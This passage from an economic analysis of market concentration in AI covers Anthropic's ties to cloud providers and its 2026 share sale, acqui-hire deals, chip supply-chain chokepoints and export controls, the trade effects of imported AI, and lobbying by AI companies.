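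Many of those customers also come through the cloud providers. Their online marketplaces brought in 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47 percent in 2025 and 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The marketplace bills the customer, takes a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. If Anthropic fell out with a provider, it could lose both computing capacity and sales.

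In its October 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete, Forlini reports. The providers would clearly have a motive to do this, but the warning is not evidence that any of them has, because companies list a wide range of possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

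### Large shareholders without votes

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares in Anthropic, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but generally carry no votes, so neither can simply vote to change how the company is run. An amended version of the filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent after the share sale.

Control of Anthropic lies with its founders and a trust rather than with platform companies. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic explains that a company owned by its seven co-founders holds one share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as leaving the founders largely in charge, because they can overrule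 the trust with the employees' support. The trust would take over once enough founders had left.

These arrangements protect Anthropic from a takeover and from ordinary shareholder pressure, but not from a supplier that raises its prices or favours its own laboratory.

### Control without ownership

Rikap's central argument is that large technology companies can control others without owning them. She compares this to franchising. A restaurant chain may own none of its restaurants, yet it sets the menu and takes part of every sale because it owns the brand and the recipes. She says cloud providers control start-ups in a similar way, through their computing services, their software and their knowledge of how the parts fit together. Rikap calls start-ups that build their products on one company's cloud "endless rent payers". They must keep paying that company, and they cannot inspect the software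 they rent to learn how to replace it.

Rikap supports this with investment data. In 2023 Google, Microsoft and Amazon provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised, and they held about 65 percent of the world cloud market. Only two funders had invested in more AI start-ups than Google since ChatGPT's release. Rikap also maps the most frequent investors and concludes that large technology companies control most AI start-ups. That conclusion is too strong, because the data show only which investors took part, and a company can hold a few percent of a start-up without having any say in its research.

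The best example for Rikap's thesis is Sam Altman's dismissal as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. Microsoft had no vote on the board that dismissed him, but it offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and within five days he was back in his post. Rikap concludes that OpenAI had been Microsoft's "satellite" since 2019. However, nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft's offer would have had little effect without them.

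In March 2025, Britain's competition authority reached the more moderate conclusion that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI's policy since 2019 but had not gained control of the company. Other evidence also fits influence better than control. OpenAI has bought computing capacity from Microsoft's rivals and ended its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, and Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report. Rikap also gives Microsoft's ownership of OpenAI as 49 percent, but that figure was widely reported to be Microsoft's share of future profits under the old structure. Its shareholding after the 2025 restructuring was far smaller.

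Defenders of the partnerships argue that the deals created competitors that could not otherwise have existed, and that without them Google might have had the market largely to itself. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that the new wave of AI favours newcomers such as OpenAI. Google bought DeepMind, which now builds models only for Google. OpenAI and Anthropic took platform companies' money but stayed separate, and both now compete with Google to build the most advanced models.

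*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) warns more broadly that intervening against AI companies' market power could raise prices and reduce quality in the long run. It draws on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on how the hope of monopoly profits encourages companies to innovate. This argument supports letting successful developers earn high profits. It does less to justify contracts that give a supplier a share in its customers, since those can also reduce what the people who built a new developer earn from its success.

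It is hard to know what would have happened without the cloud providers. Investment funds led Anthropic's later rounds, including $13 billion in September 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026, and Musk's xAI reached the frontier without a cloud provider as its main backer. That suggests other money was available. But funds may have invested so much in Anthropic only because the earlier deals had given it enough chips to show what it could do. The deals probably did make OpenAI and Anthropic stronger rivals to Google, and Rikap's evidence does not rule this out. Both companies still depend on a few suppliers despite their growth.

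### Hiring the staff and leaving the company

A platform company can also absorb a start-up without buying it. It pays for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology and hires the founders and key staff. The start-up uses the licence fee to repay its investors and, if it survives, continues as a much smaller business. The platform company gets most of what it wanted and may avoid the review that a full merger would bring.

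Microsoft followed this pattern in March 2024, when it reportedly paid about $650 million in a deal with Inflection AI. Amazon hired the leaders of another start-up, Adept, three months later. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion for a licence from Character.AI and rehired that company's co-founder Noam Shazeer, who wrote the transformer paper with seven others. Meta went further in June 2025, when it bought 49 percent of the data company Scale AI for about $14 billion and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's own AI work.

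Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that hiring Inflection's team counted as a merger under British law, then cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor to matter. That decision is hard to fault on its own terms. But if larger companies hire away each promising team before it becomes a serious competitor, the authorities may clear every deal while the number of developers falls.

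These deals also help competition in one way. People are more willing to start or invest in an AI company if they will still get a large payout when it fails.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download open-weight models. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at about $150 million. The price is about 86 times that, so Nvidia presumably values something other than the company's sales.

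Nvidia may value the growth of open-weight models because businesses that download them need chips to run them, and Nvidia sells most of those chips. That gives it a good reason to keep Hugging Face free and popular. But Nvidia also wants those businesses to choose its chips over Google's or AMD's. It could make models on Hugging Face run best with CUDA, its own software, which works only on its own hardware. Users might hardly notice, because everything would still be available and would just work a little better on Nvidia's hardware.

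The US Department of Justice is asking whether the deal could close off an important way for developers to get models, or tie those developers to Nvidia's computing systems. European officials are examining Nvidia's promise to keep the site open and neutral between hardware makers. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate, arguing that Europe could replace its dependence on American models with dependence on American chips.

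Hugging Face is too small to trigger an automatic European review, which normally requires at least two of the merging companies to each have EU sales above €250 million. Nvidia is challenging an earlier European review of a company below the threshold, and the EU's highest court is due to rule in December.

### Personal agents

A personal agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, for example by booking a table or buying groceries. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists six companies that have released one for the general public since the middle of 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Meta's is called Muse, and OpenAI's are called Dots. According to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by late October, when it had been available for about six weeks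 (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

Agents make a platform company's other products more useful to its AI business. Colville counts 29 Google products that Google's assistant can draw on, including Gmail, Maps and the Android operating system, and 18 Microsoft products that Microsoft's assistant can use. An agent that can already read a person's email and calendar needs less setup, and Google can promote its agent on every Android phone. OpenAI has to ask users to connect their accounts one by one, and it needs permission from the companies that provide those accounts.

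Agents could also recreate the two-sided platform. If most people shopped through one agent, its owner could charge shops for access to those customers, as a delivery app charges restaurants. Customers would rarely see the options the agent left out, so they would struggle to tell whether it had chosen the best product or the one with the highest commission. Colville fears that the same companies could influence which news people see.

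This is still a prediction about products that are only months old, and Colville writes as a campaigner against monopolies. Agents could even weaken existing platforms, because an agent can compare twenty shops as easily as one and has no habit of returning to a familiar website. Switching agents might also become easy if a new one could copy the old one's memory and settings.

Platform companies can try to keep other developers' AI agents off their services. Amazon sued the AI start-up Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon's site through customers' accounts. Amazon said the agent was disguised as an ordinary browser, while Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. Companies that own shops and email services will have a large advantage if they can refuse outside agents while admitting their own.

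### Do public investors make developers more independent?

Anthropic began selling its shares to the public on 19 November 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it was the largest such sale on record, at about $81 billion. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, writes that SpaceX went public in June and that OpenAI should follow in 2027. Once public, each company can raise large sums without asking a cloud provider for money.

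*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic already had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. The sale brings that to about $200 billion. Tully puts Anthropic's contracts for computing services and equipment at $630 billion and reports that it cannot cancel 70 percent of that, or $441 billion. The cash would cover less than half of the $441 billion. Other totals range from $475 billion for cloud services alone, in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), to Mowshowitz's $800 billion. The totals differ mostly because they include different leases and options. The payments are spread over many years, and Anthropic expects to cover most of them with money from its customers.

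Even well-funded developers still need to find chips and data centres. Anthropic has widened its choice of suppliers, partly by using software that moves work between Google's, Amazon's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. It has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX by 2029, though SpaceX trains competing models. It is also equipping its own data centres, a project it calls Anthropic Direct, with lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years. Yet Forlini lists Google ($20 billion) and Amazon ($15 billion) among the project's potential financiers, behind the chip company Broadcom ($42 billion).

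Borrowing can make these ties harder to see. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors pieced together one such arrangement from several companies' filings. A company created for the deal bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It owes about $35 billion, of which $29 billion is guaranteed by Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and earns money when Google sells them. If Anthropic stopped paying, the loss would fall largely on one of the businesses that profited from the original sale.

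Public investors have therefore reduced Anthropic's need for cloud providers' money more than its need for their machines. Owning equipment should make Anthropic less dependent on those machines over time, but a developer that owns its chips or commits to long leases cannot easily cut its costs when demand falls.

### If the boom ends

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic itself has. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can reduce their use or leave with little notice. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than it earned between April and June.

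This mismatch is dangerous. Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, owes $40 billion for computing and spends $15 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $5 billion. If a price war cuts its revenue by a quarter, it loses $10 billion a year. Stopping all research would not help much, because it would still owe the $40 billion. Google could survive the same price war on its advertising income.

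In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, expects dominant companies to use a bust to absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. He compares AI with the American railways. Many railways failed after the financial panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. A cloud provider would be unusually well placed to absorb a struggling AI developer in a similar way, because it could accept shares or a technology licence in place of unpaid bills and would already know the developer's business well.

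The railway comparison is imperfect, because J.P. Morgan, who reorganised many of the bankrupt lines, was a banker and not a rival railway owner. The telecommunications bust also spread the benefits more widely. Companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and after many collapsed, internet companies could use the cables cheaply. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, thinks utilities and infrastructure funds could be the ones to buy assets cheaply this time. They would get buildings and power connections that last for decades. Chips lose their value within a few years, so a newcomer would have to buy them cheaply and use them soon. Open-weight models would also survive a crash, as Princeton CITP points out, and anyone could keep building with them.

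The platform companies would also be harmed. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one place could spread. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Anthropic alone has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. If it could not pay, Amazon and Google would lose one of their biggest customers, and their shares in it would fall in value. They might well prefer to renegotiate and keep it in business, but a developer that relied on its suppliers' goodwill to survive would have little independence in practice.

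## The international chip supply chain and the governments that control it

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which provide cloud computing to AI developers, all design AI chips but cannot manufacture them, so they rely on other companies. Making an advanced chip involves work in several countries, and some stages can be done by only one to three companies in the world. A government with authority over one of those companies can influence who gets the chips.

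### From quartz to data centre

An AI chip begins as quartz, one of the most common minerals on Earth. Refiners turn it into silicon, and China produces 87 percent of the world's silicon metal, according to Akimitsu. Five companies make about 90 percent of the wafers, the thin discs on which manufacturers print circuits. Nvidia and other companies design those circuits with specialised software, and three suppliers hold 74 percent of the market for that software.

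A machine from the Dutch company ASML prints the circuits by projecting a pattern onto the wafer in extreme-ultraviolet light. The manufacturer repeats this and other steps many times to build the chip in layers. Taiwan makes about 92 percent of the most advanced processors, nearly all of them at TSMC.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it in large quantities. TSMC usually joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. The finished units go into servers in data centres, where electricity is often the scarce input. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, compared with under two years in 2008.

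Akimitsu put most of these stages on a single scale, the HHI, as of July 2026:

| Stage | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China, 99 percent | 9,804 |
| Silicon metal production | China, 87 percent | 7,590 |
| Chip-design software | Three companies, 74 percent | 2,030 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100 percent | 10,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies, 100 percent | 4,174 |
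| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90 percent | 8,100 |
| Cloud computing | Three companies, 63 percent | 1,410 |

Cloud computing is the only stage in the table that scores under 1,800 points, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Most public debate about competition in AI concerns cloud computing and the models themselves, which Akimitsu thinks is the wrong focus.

### Why so few suppliers are left

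ASML spent about two decades developing extreme-ultraviolet machines, while its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon gave up. It buys the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and relies on an American subsidiary for the light source. The entry formula used earlier, n = √(S/F) − 1, shows how such a market can have room for only one firm. One firm can survive when the market is four times the fixed cost, but two firms need a market nine times the fixed cost. If each country had been a separate market, none might have been large enough for even one maker.

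TSMC makes chips that other companies design, and it sells none under its own name. Nvidia, AMD and Apple can therefore all use it without helping a direct competitor, and their combined orders pay for factories that cost around $20 billion each. Few manufacturers could keep up with that spending. GlobalFoundries, for example, stopped trying to make the most advanced chips in 2018.

Mineral supply is also concentrated mainly because of where companies built refineries. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of the world's graphite. It has barely 1 percent of cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the metal. For rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, the index of concentration by country rises from 3,394 for reserves to 5,054 for mining and 8,100 for processing.

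Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Each closure made commercial sense, but together they left buyers dependent on China. A new refinery elsewhere would have to compete with Chinese companies that have two decades more experience and could undercut it until it failed.

### How reliable the figures are

As with his OpenRouter figure, Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small suppliers that appear only as a group, so each index is a minimum. He also labels each figure by the quality of its data. Mineral production comes from official statistics, several of the chip figures are estimates by market-research firms, and the cloud figure is a proxy that uses revenue in place of computing capacity.

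The scores are consistent with the market shares. TSMC's 90 percent of packaging contributes 8,100 points (90²), and China's 99 percent of gallium contributes 9,801. Memory shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent give exactly 4,174. Three cloud companies with a combined 63 percent must contribute at least 1,323 points, so 1,410 is plausible. These calculations don't verify the shares themselves, and small errors in the shares matter. If TSMC had 80 percent of packaging, its contribution would fall to 6,400.

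The packaging figure also depends on a narrow definition of the market. It covers only CoWoS, TSMC's own packaging process, so the market will always look concentrated. Intel and others offer alternatives, although customers cannot quickly redesign their chips to use them.

A bigger problem is that the scale mixes companies with countries. If ten equal Chinese companies produced all of China's gallium, the index by company would be only about 980. Buyers could get a good price by making the ten compete, but an export ban would stop all of them from selling abroad at once. The gallium figure therefore measures a government's power to cut off supply, and is a poor guide to any company's market power.

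### Losing supply or paying more

Akimitsu argues that the danger from minerals is losing the supply altogether, because a higher price would hardly matter. He relies on a standard result in economics. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, then for small changes:

percentage change in product cost = θ × percentage change in input price

Suppose a component costs $1,000 to make and contains $1 of gallium, so gallium's share of the cost, θ, is 0.001. If gallium became ten times as expensive and the manufacturer used the same amount, the component would cost $9 more to make, a rise of 0.9 percent. Without gallium, the manufacturer could not make the component.

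However, gallium's low share of manufacturing costs also makes a lasting shortage less likely. A manufacturer whose total costs barely change when gallium's price rises tenfold can outbid other users or pay for an expensive new source. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing aluminium and zinc operations could yield five times current production. Since 2023, companies have announced projects to recover gallium in Australia, Canada, Greece and elsewhere. A sudden ban could still do damage before those projects were ready. ASML's lithography machines are much harder to replace, since no amount of money would quickly create an equivalent supplier.

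AI processors are mostly silicon. Gallium goes mainly into the power equipment and optical links around them, where manufacturers can sometimes substitute other materials that perform less well.

Price matters far more for finished chips. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers account for 60 percent of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, so a 10 percent rise in server prices would raise the total cost by 6 percent.

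Prices rise further when a product passes through several powerful sellers in turn, as the economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950. Suppose customers would use 100 units of computing if it were free and one unit fewer for each dollar added to the price, and that supplying it costs nothing. A monopoly that both made the chips and ran the cloud would charge $50, sell 50 units and earn $2,500. If a chipmaker and a cloud provider are separate monopolies, the chipmaker charges the provider $50 a unit and the provider charges customers $75. Customers then buy only 25 units, and the two companies earn $1,875 between them.

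### How states use the hubs

Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* that globalisation often concentrates power, rather than spreading it as many people expected, because economic networks grow unevenly and a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A state can use a hub to collect information about everyone who depends on it (the "panopticon effect") or to cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect"). They say the state needs legal authority over the hub, and domestic institutions that let it use that authority, to do either.

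Farrell told Krugman (2026), in *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, that the idea came from research on US-European privacy disputes involving SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. American officials searched SWIFT's records for terrorist funding after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions that Washington had pressed for.

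The United States has direct authority over Nvidia and the main makers of chip-design software. It also claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, which lets it restrict what TSMC produces for Chinese customers. The Dutch government has authority over ASML, so Washington needed Dutch cooperation to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. China has authority over its mineral refineries and has a licensing system for exports.

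### American controls on chips

American policy has changed direction several times since the first broad controls in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

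In January 2026 the US government made it easier to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip from the generation before its newest. Officials now consider each application, where previously they presumed they would refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits total shipments of a chip to China to half the number sold for use in the United States, and requires an independent American laboratory to test samples. Exporters must also list any remote users from China and seven other places. These rules give the US government information about Chinese computing as well as a way to limit it.

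The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government then became the main obstacle, restricting imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, without saying why.

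Chinese companies owned the equivalent of roughly one million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, according to the estimates given earlier. An H200 calculates at about the same speed as an H100 and differs mainly in having better memory, so 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have increased that total by more than half.

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not legally buy, as long as the chips were in a data centre outside China, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* explains. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H200s. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading American developers by compute, used roughly 800 times that amount at the end of 2025. Data centres that already exceed the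 limit have 90 days to get a licence.

### Chinese controls on minerals

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in December 2024. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China placed controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened them that October. In *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, Teer (2026) counts new Chinese controls on gallium, rare earths and at least seven other materials between 2023 and 2026.

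Many of the toughest measures are now on hold. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October 2025, China suspended its newest rare-earth controls and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It has extended the suspension of the rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), and the suspension of the sales ban to 27 January 2027. A separate ban on exports for American military use still applies, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). These short extensions let Beijing keep threatening to restore the restrictions while the two governments negotiate over trade.

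China's ban on gallium exports to the United States was a limited test of Akimitsu's argument about lost supply. Gallium prices outside China rose sharply, but most AI chips are made in Taiwan, which the ban did not cover. A ban on exports to Taiwan and South Korea would be far more dangerous.

Setser's *Weaponizing Interdependence* argues that China's use of its minerals to retaliate against American tariffs set a precedent more important than the tariffs. The retaliation showed that both sides have chokepoints. But China's advantage may not last as long as its rivals', because other countries know how to refine gallium and could do so again within years. Copying ASML's chipmaking machines is likely to take China longer.

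### Did the chip controls slow China down?

A country that loses access to a supply-chain hub has a strong reason to build its own, so chip controls could hold Chinese developers back at first but help their domestic suppliers later. It is fairly clear that the controls have limited Chinese companies' compute. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned less compute than OpenAI alone was using, excluding smuggled and rented chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

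People who think the controls failed also often cite DeepSeek. *Beyond Big Tech Geopolitics*, an essay from the advocacy group Transnational Institute, argues that the company turned the restrictions into an opportunity to build more efficient models. Scarcity does give engineers a reason to economise. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls and could sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese developers could do without American chips.

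There is better evidence that China is replacing those chips. James reports that Chinese-made chips dominated the home market by August 2026. The American controls were only one cause, because China had subsidised its chip industry since 2014 and was limiting H200 imports itself. A high market share also does not mean that Chinese chips are as good as Nvidia's, because these restrictions left Nvidia hardly able to compete. Chinese companies bought $2.4 billion of licensed Nvidia chips in the quarter to 25 October, which they would have had little reason to do if local chips met all their needs.

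Chinese chipmakers also face the same chokepoints further up the chain. They cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and since December 2024 the United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips.

The controls have probably greatly reduced the compute available to Chinese developers but delayed their frontier models much less. These developers can learn from published research and other companies' models, and a shortage of chips may hurt them more when they serve millions of customers or run many experiments. Nobody knows how quickly China's chip industry would have grown without the controls, so it is too early to say which effect will be larger.

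### China's separate platform economy

Chinese platform companies grew with little American competition at home. China blocked Facebook in 2009, and Google closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after refusing to keep censoring the results. Baidu became the leading search engine, Tencent dominated messaging and Alibaba led online shopping. The same mechanisms that made Google and Facebook dominant therefore produced a second set of dominant companies in China.

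Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent now play much the same role in AI as American ones. Alibaba rents out cloud computing and trains its own Qwen models, and both companies have invested in Moonshot AI. A Chinese start-up can therefore depend on a direct competitor for money and computing, as Anthropic does on Google.

The Chinese state has more direct power over its platforms than the American government has over its own. Alibaba accepted the record $2.8 billion fine that regulators imposed in April 2021, whereas Google is still fighting its American search case. Later that year 33 Chinese technology companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, signed a pledge to avoid monopolistic practices.

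TNI estimates that Chinese companies' share of the world technology sector's stock-market value fell from about 20 percent in 2019 to under 5 percent at the end of 2024, and it mainly blames American sanctions. But Beijing's crackdown on technology companies and the boom in American technology shares happened in the same years, so the fall is a poor measure of the sanctions' effect.

Because frontier developers are split between these two economies, Akimitsu's index by country is bound to be high, since even two countries with equal shares would score 5,000. His provisional 2026 figure of 5,539 matches three countries producing 16, 6 and 1 of that year's 23 models. If one of the leading country's models had come from the second country instead, the index would have been about 5,200.

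### Countries with no frontier developer

Many other governments are paying for their own computing. Denmark's first AI supercomputer, Gefion, opened in late 2024 with 1,528 Nvidia H100s, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI was using a year later. India subsidises access to tens of thousands of chips and supports several companies that are building Indian models. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. The European Union plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, but each would still have much less computing power than the leading American developers.

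Such projects can support scientists, public services and languages that large developers neglect. They reduce dependence on foreign models more than on foreign chips, because Gefion and the Swiss machine both use Nvidia chips. TNI favours local hardware for local needs, but warns that rival national systems could lead to costly duplication.

The American rule of November 2026 makes some national projects harder by requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The stated reason is the risk that the chips would end up in China. Qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud provider can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can, which encourages Brazilian developers to rent computing power.

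Countries with large markets have some bargaining power. Indonesia banned sales of the iPhone 16 because Apple had not met a rule on local components, and Apple responded by proposing to invest $100 million in a plant there.

### AI as an imported input

Most countries will buy much of their AI from abroad, whatever they build at home. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a small country that imports all its AI from one foreign supplier. In their model, firms in one sector can use AI to replace a group of workers, who then have to look for jobs in the other sector, where their arrival pushes wages down. The supplier charges each firm an access fee, like a subscription, and a usage fee for each unit of output.

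In standard trade models, workers who lose from cheap AI should gain when its price rises, because firms will hire some of them back. But in this model a firm either automates the work or does not, so a moderate price rise does not bring the jobs back. It does raise the price of what the firms sell, so the displaced workers remain without those jobs and also face higher prices, which the paper calls "double harm".

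Suppose cheap AI cuts a worker's daily wage from $100 to $85 while living costs stay the same. The AI supplier later raises its fees, which increases living costs by 5 percent. Even if the worker's wage recovers to $86, it buys only as much as about $82 did before.

The country as a whole can also lose. Athey and Scott Morton compare its welfare, or real income, with and without AI:

welfare ratio = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)^(1 + α/(σ − 1))

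Here m is the cost of producing one unit in the sector that can use AI, and Y is national income. A subscript of 0 means without AI and 1 means with it. α is the share of spending that goes to that sector, and σ measures how readily customers switch between its products. Each firm pays a fixed cost of F at home and an access fee of φ abroad.

Suppose α is 0.5, σ is 3, AI cuts unit costs by a fifth, and the access fee is half of F. Suppose also that national income falls by 10 percent as payments leave the country and wages drop. The three terms are then about 1.12, 0.90 and 0.88. Their product is 0.89, so the country is 11 percent worse off even though its firms have become more efficient. With no access fee and no fall in income, it would be 12 percent better off. These inputs are illustrative, and in the full model the fees determine the change in income.

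The supplier cannot charge whatever it likes, because a firm could go back to employing people, whose wages have fallen. Suppose making a product costs $10 without AI and needs $2 of labour with it. With σ at 3 and no access fee, the highest usage fee a firm will accept is $8. If the firm's fixed cost is $64 and the supplier adds an access fee of $36, the limit falls to $6:

10 × √(64/(64 + 36)) − 2 = 6

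If the government then banned access fees and wages did not change, the supplier could raise its usage fee back to $8. Athey and Scott Morton therefore argue that regulators have to consider both fees together.

Today's market, with several competing developers and falling prices, is very different from this model, which is better read as a warning about what could happen if most of those developers disappeared. The model may even be too optimistic for some countries, because it leaves out exports. If AI lowers the world price of work such as call-centre services, countries that sell that work abroad will earn less.

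Athey and Scott Morton also worry that a country could lose the skills to do the work itself, which would leave it in a weak position if its supplier raised prices or came under the control of a hostile government. A modest national computing project could help, even if it never trained a frontier model. If a country can run a good enough open-weight model on its own machines, a foreign supplier has less room to raise its fees, and losing that supplier would do less damage.

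## How economic concentration becomes political power

In 1600 the English Crown gave the East India Company a 15-year monopoly on trade with Asia. When Parliament later chartered a rival, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the rival's shares to force a merger. The government then renewed the company's monopoly in return for a £3.2 million loan to the Treasury. The company kept most of its monopoly until 1813 and its monopoly on the tea trade until 1833. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) uses this history to illustrate a loop in which companies use money to gain political power, then use that power to make more money.

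### Zingales's loop

Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, uses the term "Medici vicious circle" for the way market power and political power reinforce each other, after the banking family that came to rule Florence. Market power helps a company influence politics because it brings high profits and makes the company's promises of future jobs believable. It also gives the company a reason to seek influence, since politicians might tax its profits or open its market to rivals. If the company wins rules that keep competitors out, its market power grows and it can repeat the process.

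Firms in competitive markets have less reason to lobby. ProMarket, a website run by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains that the cost of influencing a rule usually exceeds a small firm's share of the benefit. Suppose a rule that keeps out newcomers is worth $10 million a year to an industry and takes $1 million of lobbying to win. With 100 equal firms, each would gain $100,000 a year, so none would pay for the lobbying on its own. A firm with half the market would gain $5 million a year. Small firms can share the cost through a trade association, as farmers do effectively in many countries, so political influence does not always require a concentrated market.

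Zingales accepts that companies need a voice in politics, because a state that faced no opposition might seize their property. He wants a "goldilocks" balance in which neither side dominates. AIER, an American free-market research institute, objects that he overlooks the possibility of a government controlling companies without owning them.

### What lobbying costs

AI companies have quickly increased their lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government between July and September, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, more than any other big technology company.

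The older companies still spend more on lobbying than the newer ones. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google's and Microsoft's spending had hardly changed, while Anthropic's had nearly tripled. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working early in the year for these four companies, Meta and Nvidia, or more than one for every two members of Congress.

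At their latest rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would together spend $30 million a year on lobbying. That is still only about 0.6 percent of American lobbying spending, which totalled $5.33 billion in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about two cents on lobbying for every $100 of revenue, the same proportion as Google in 2014.

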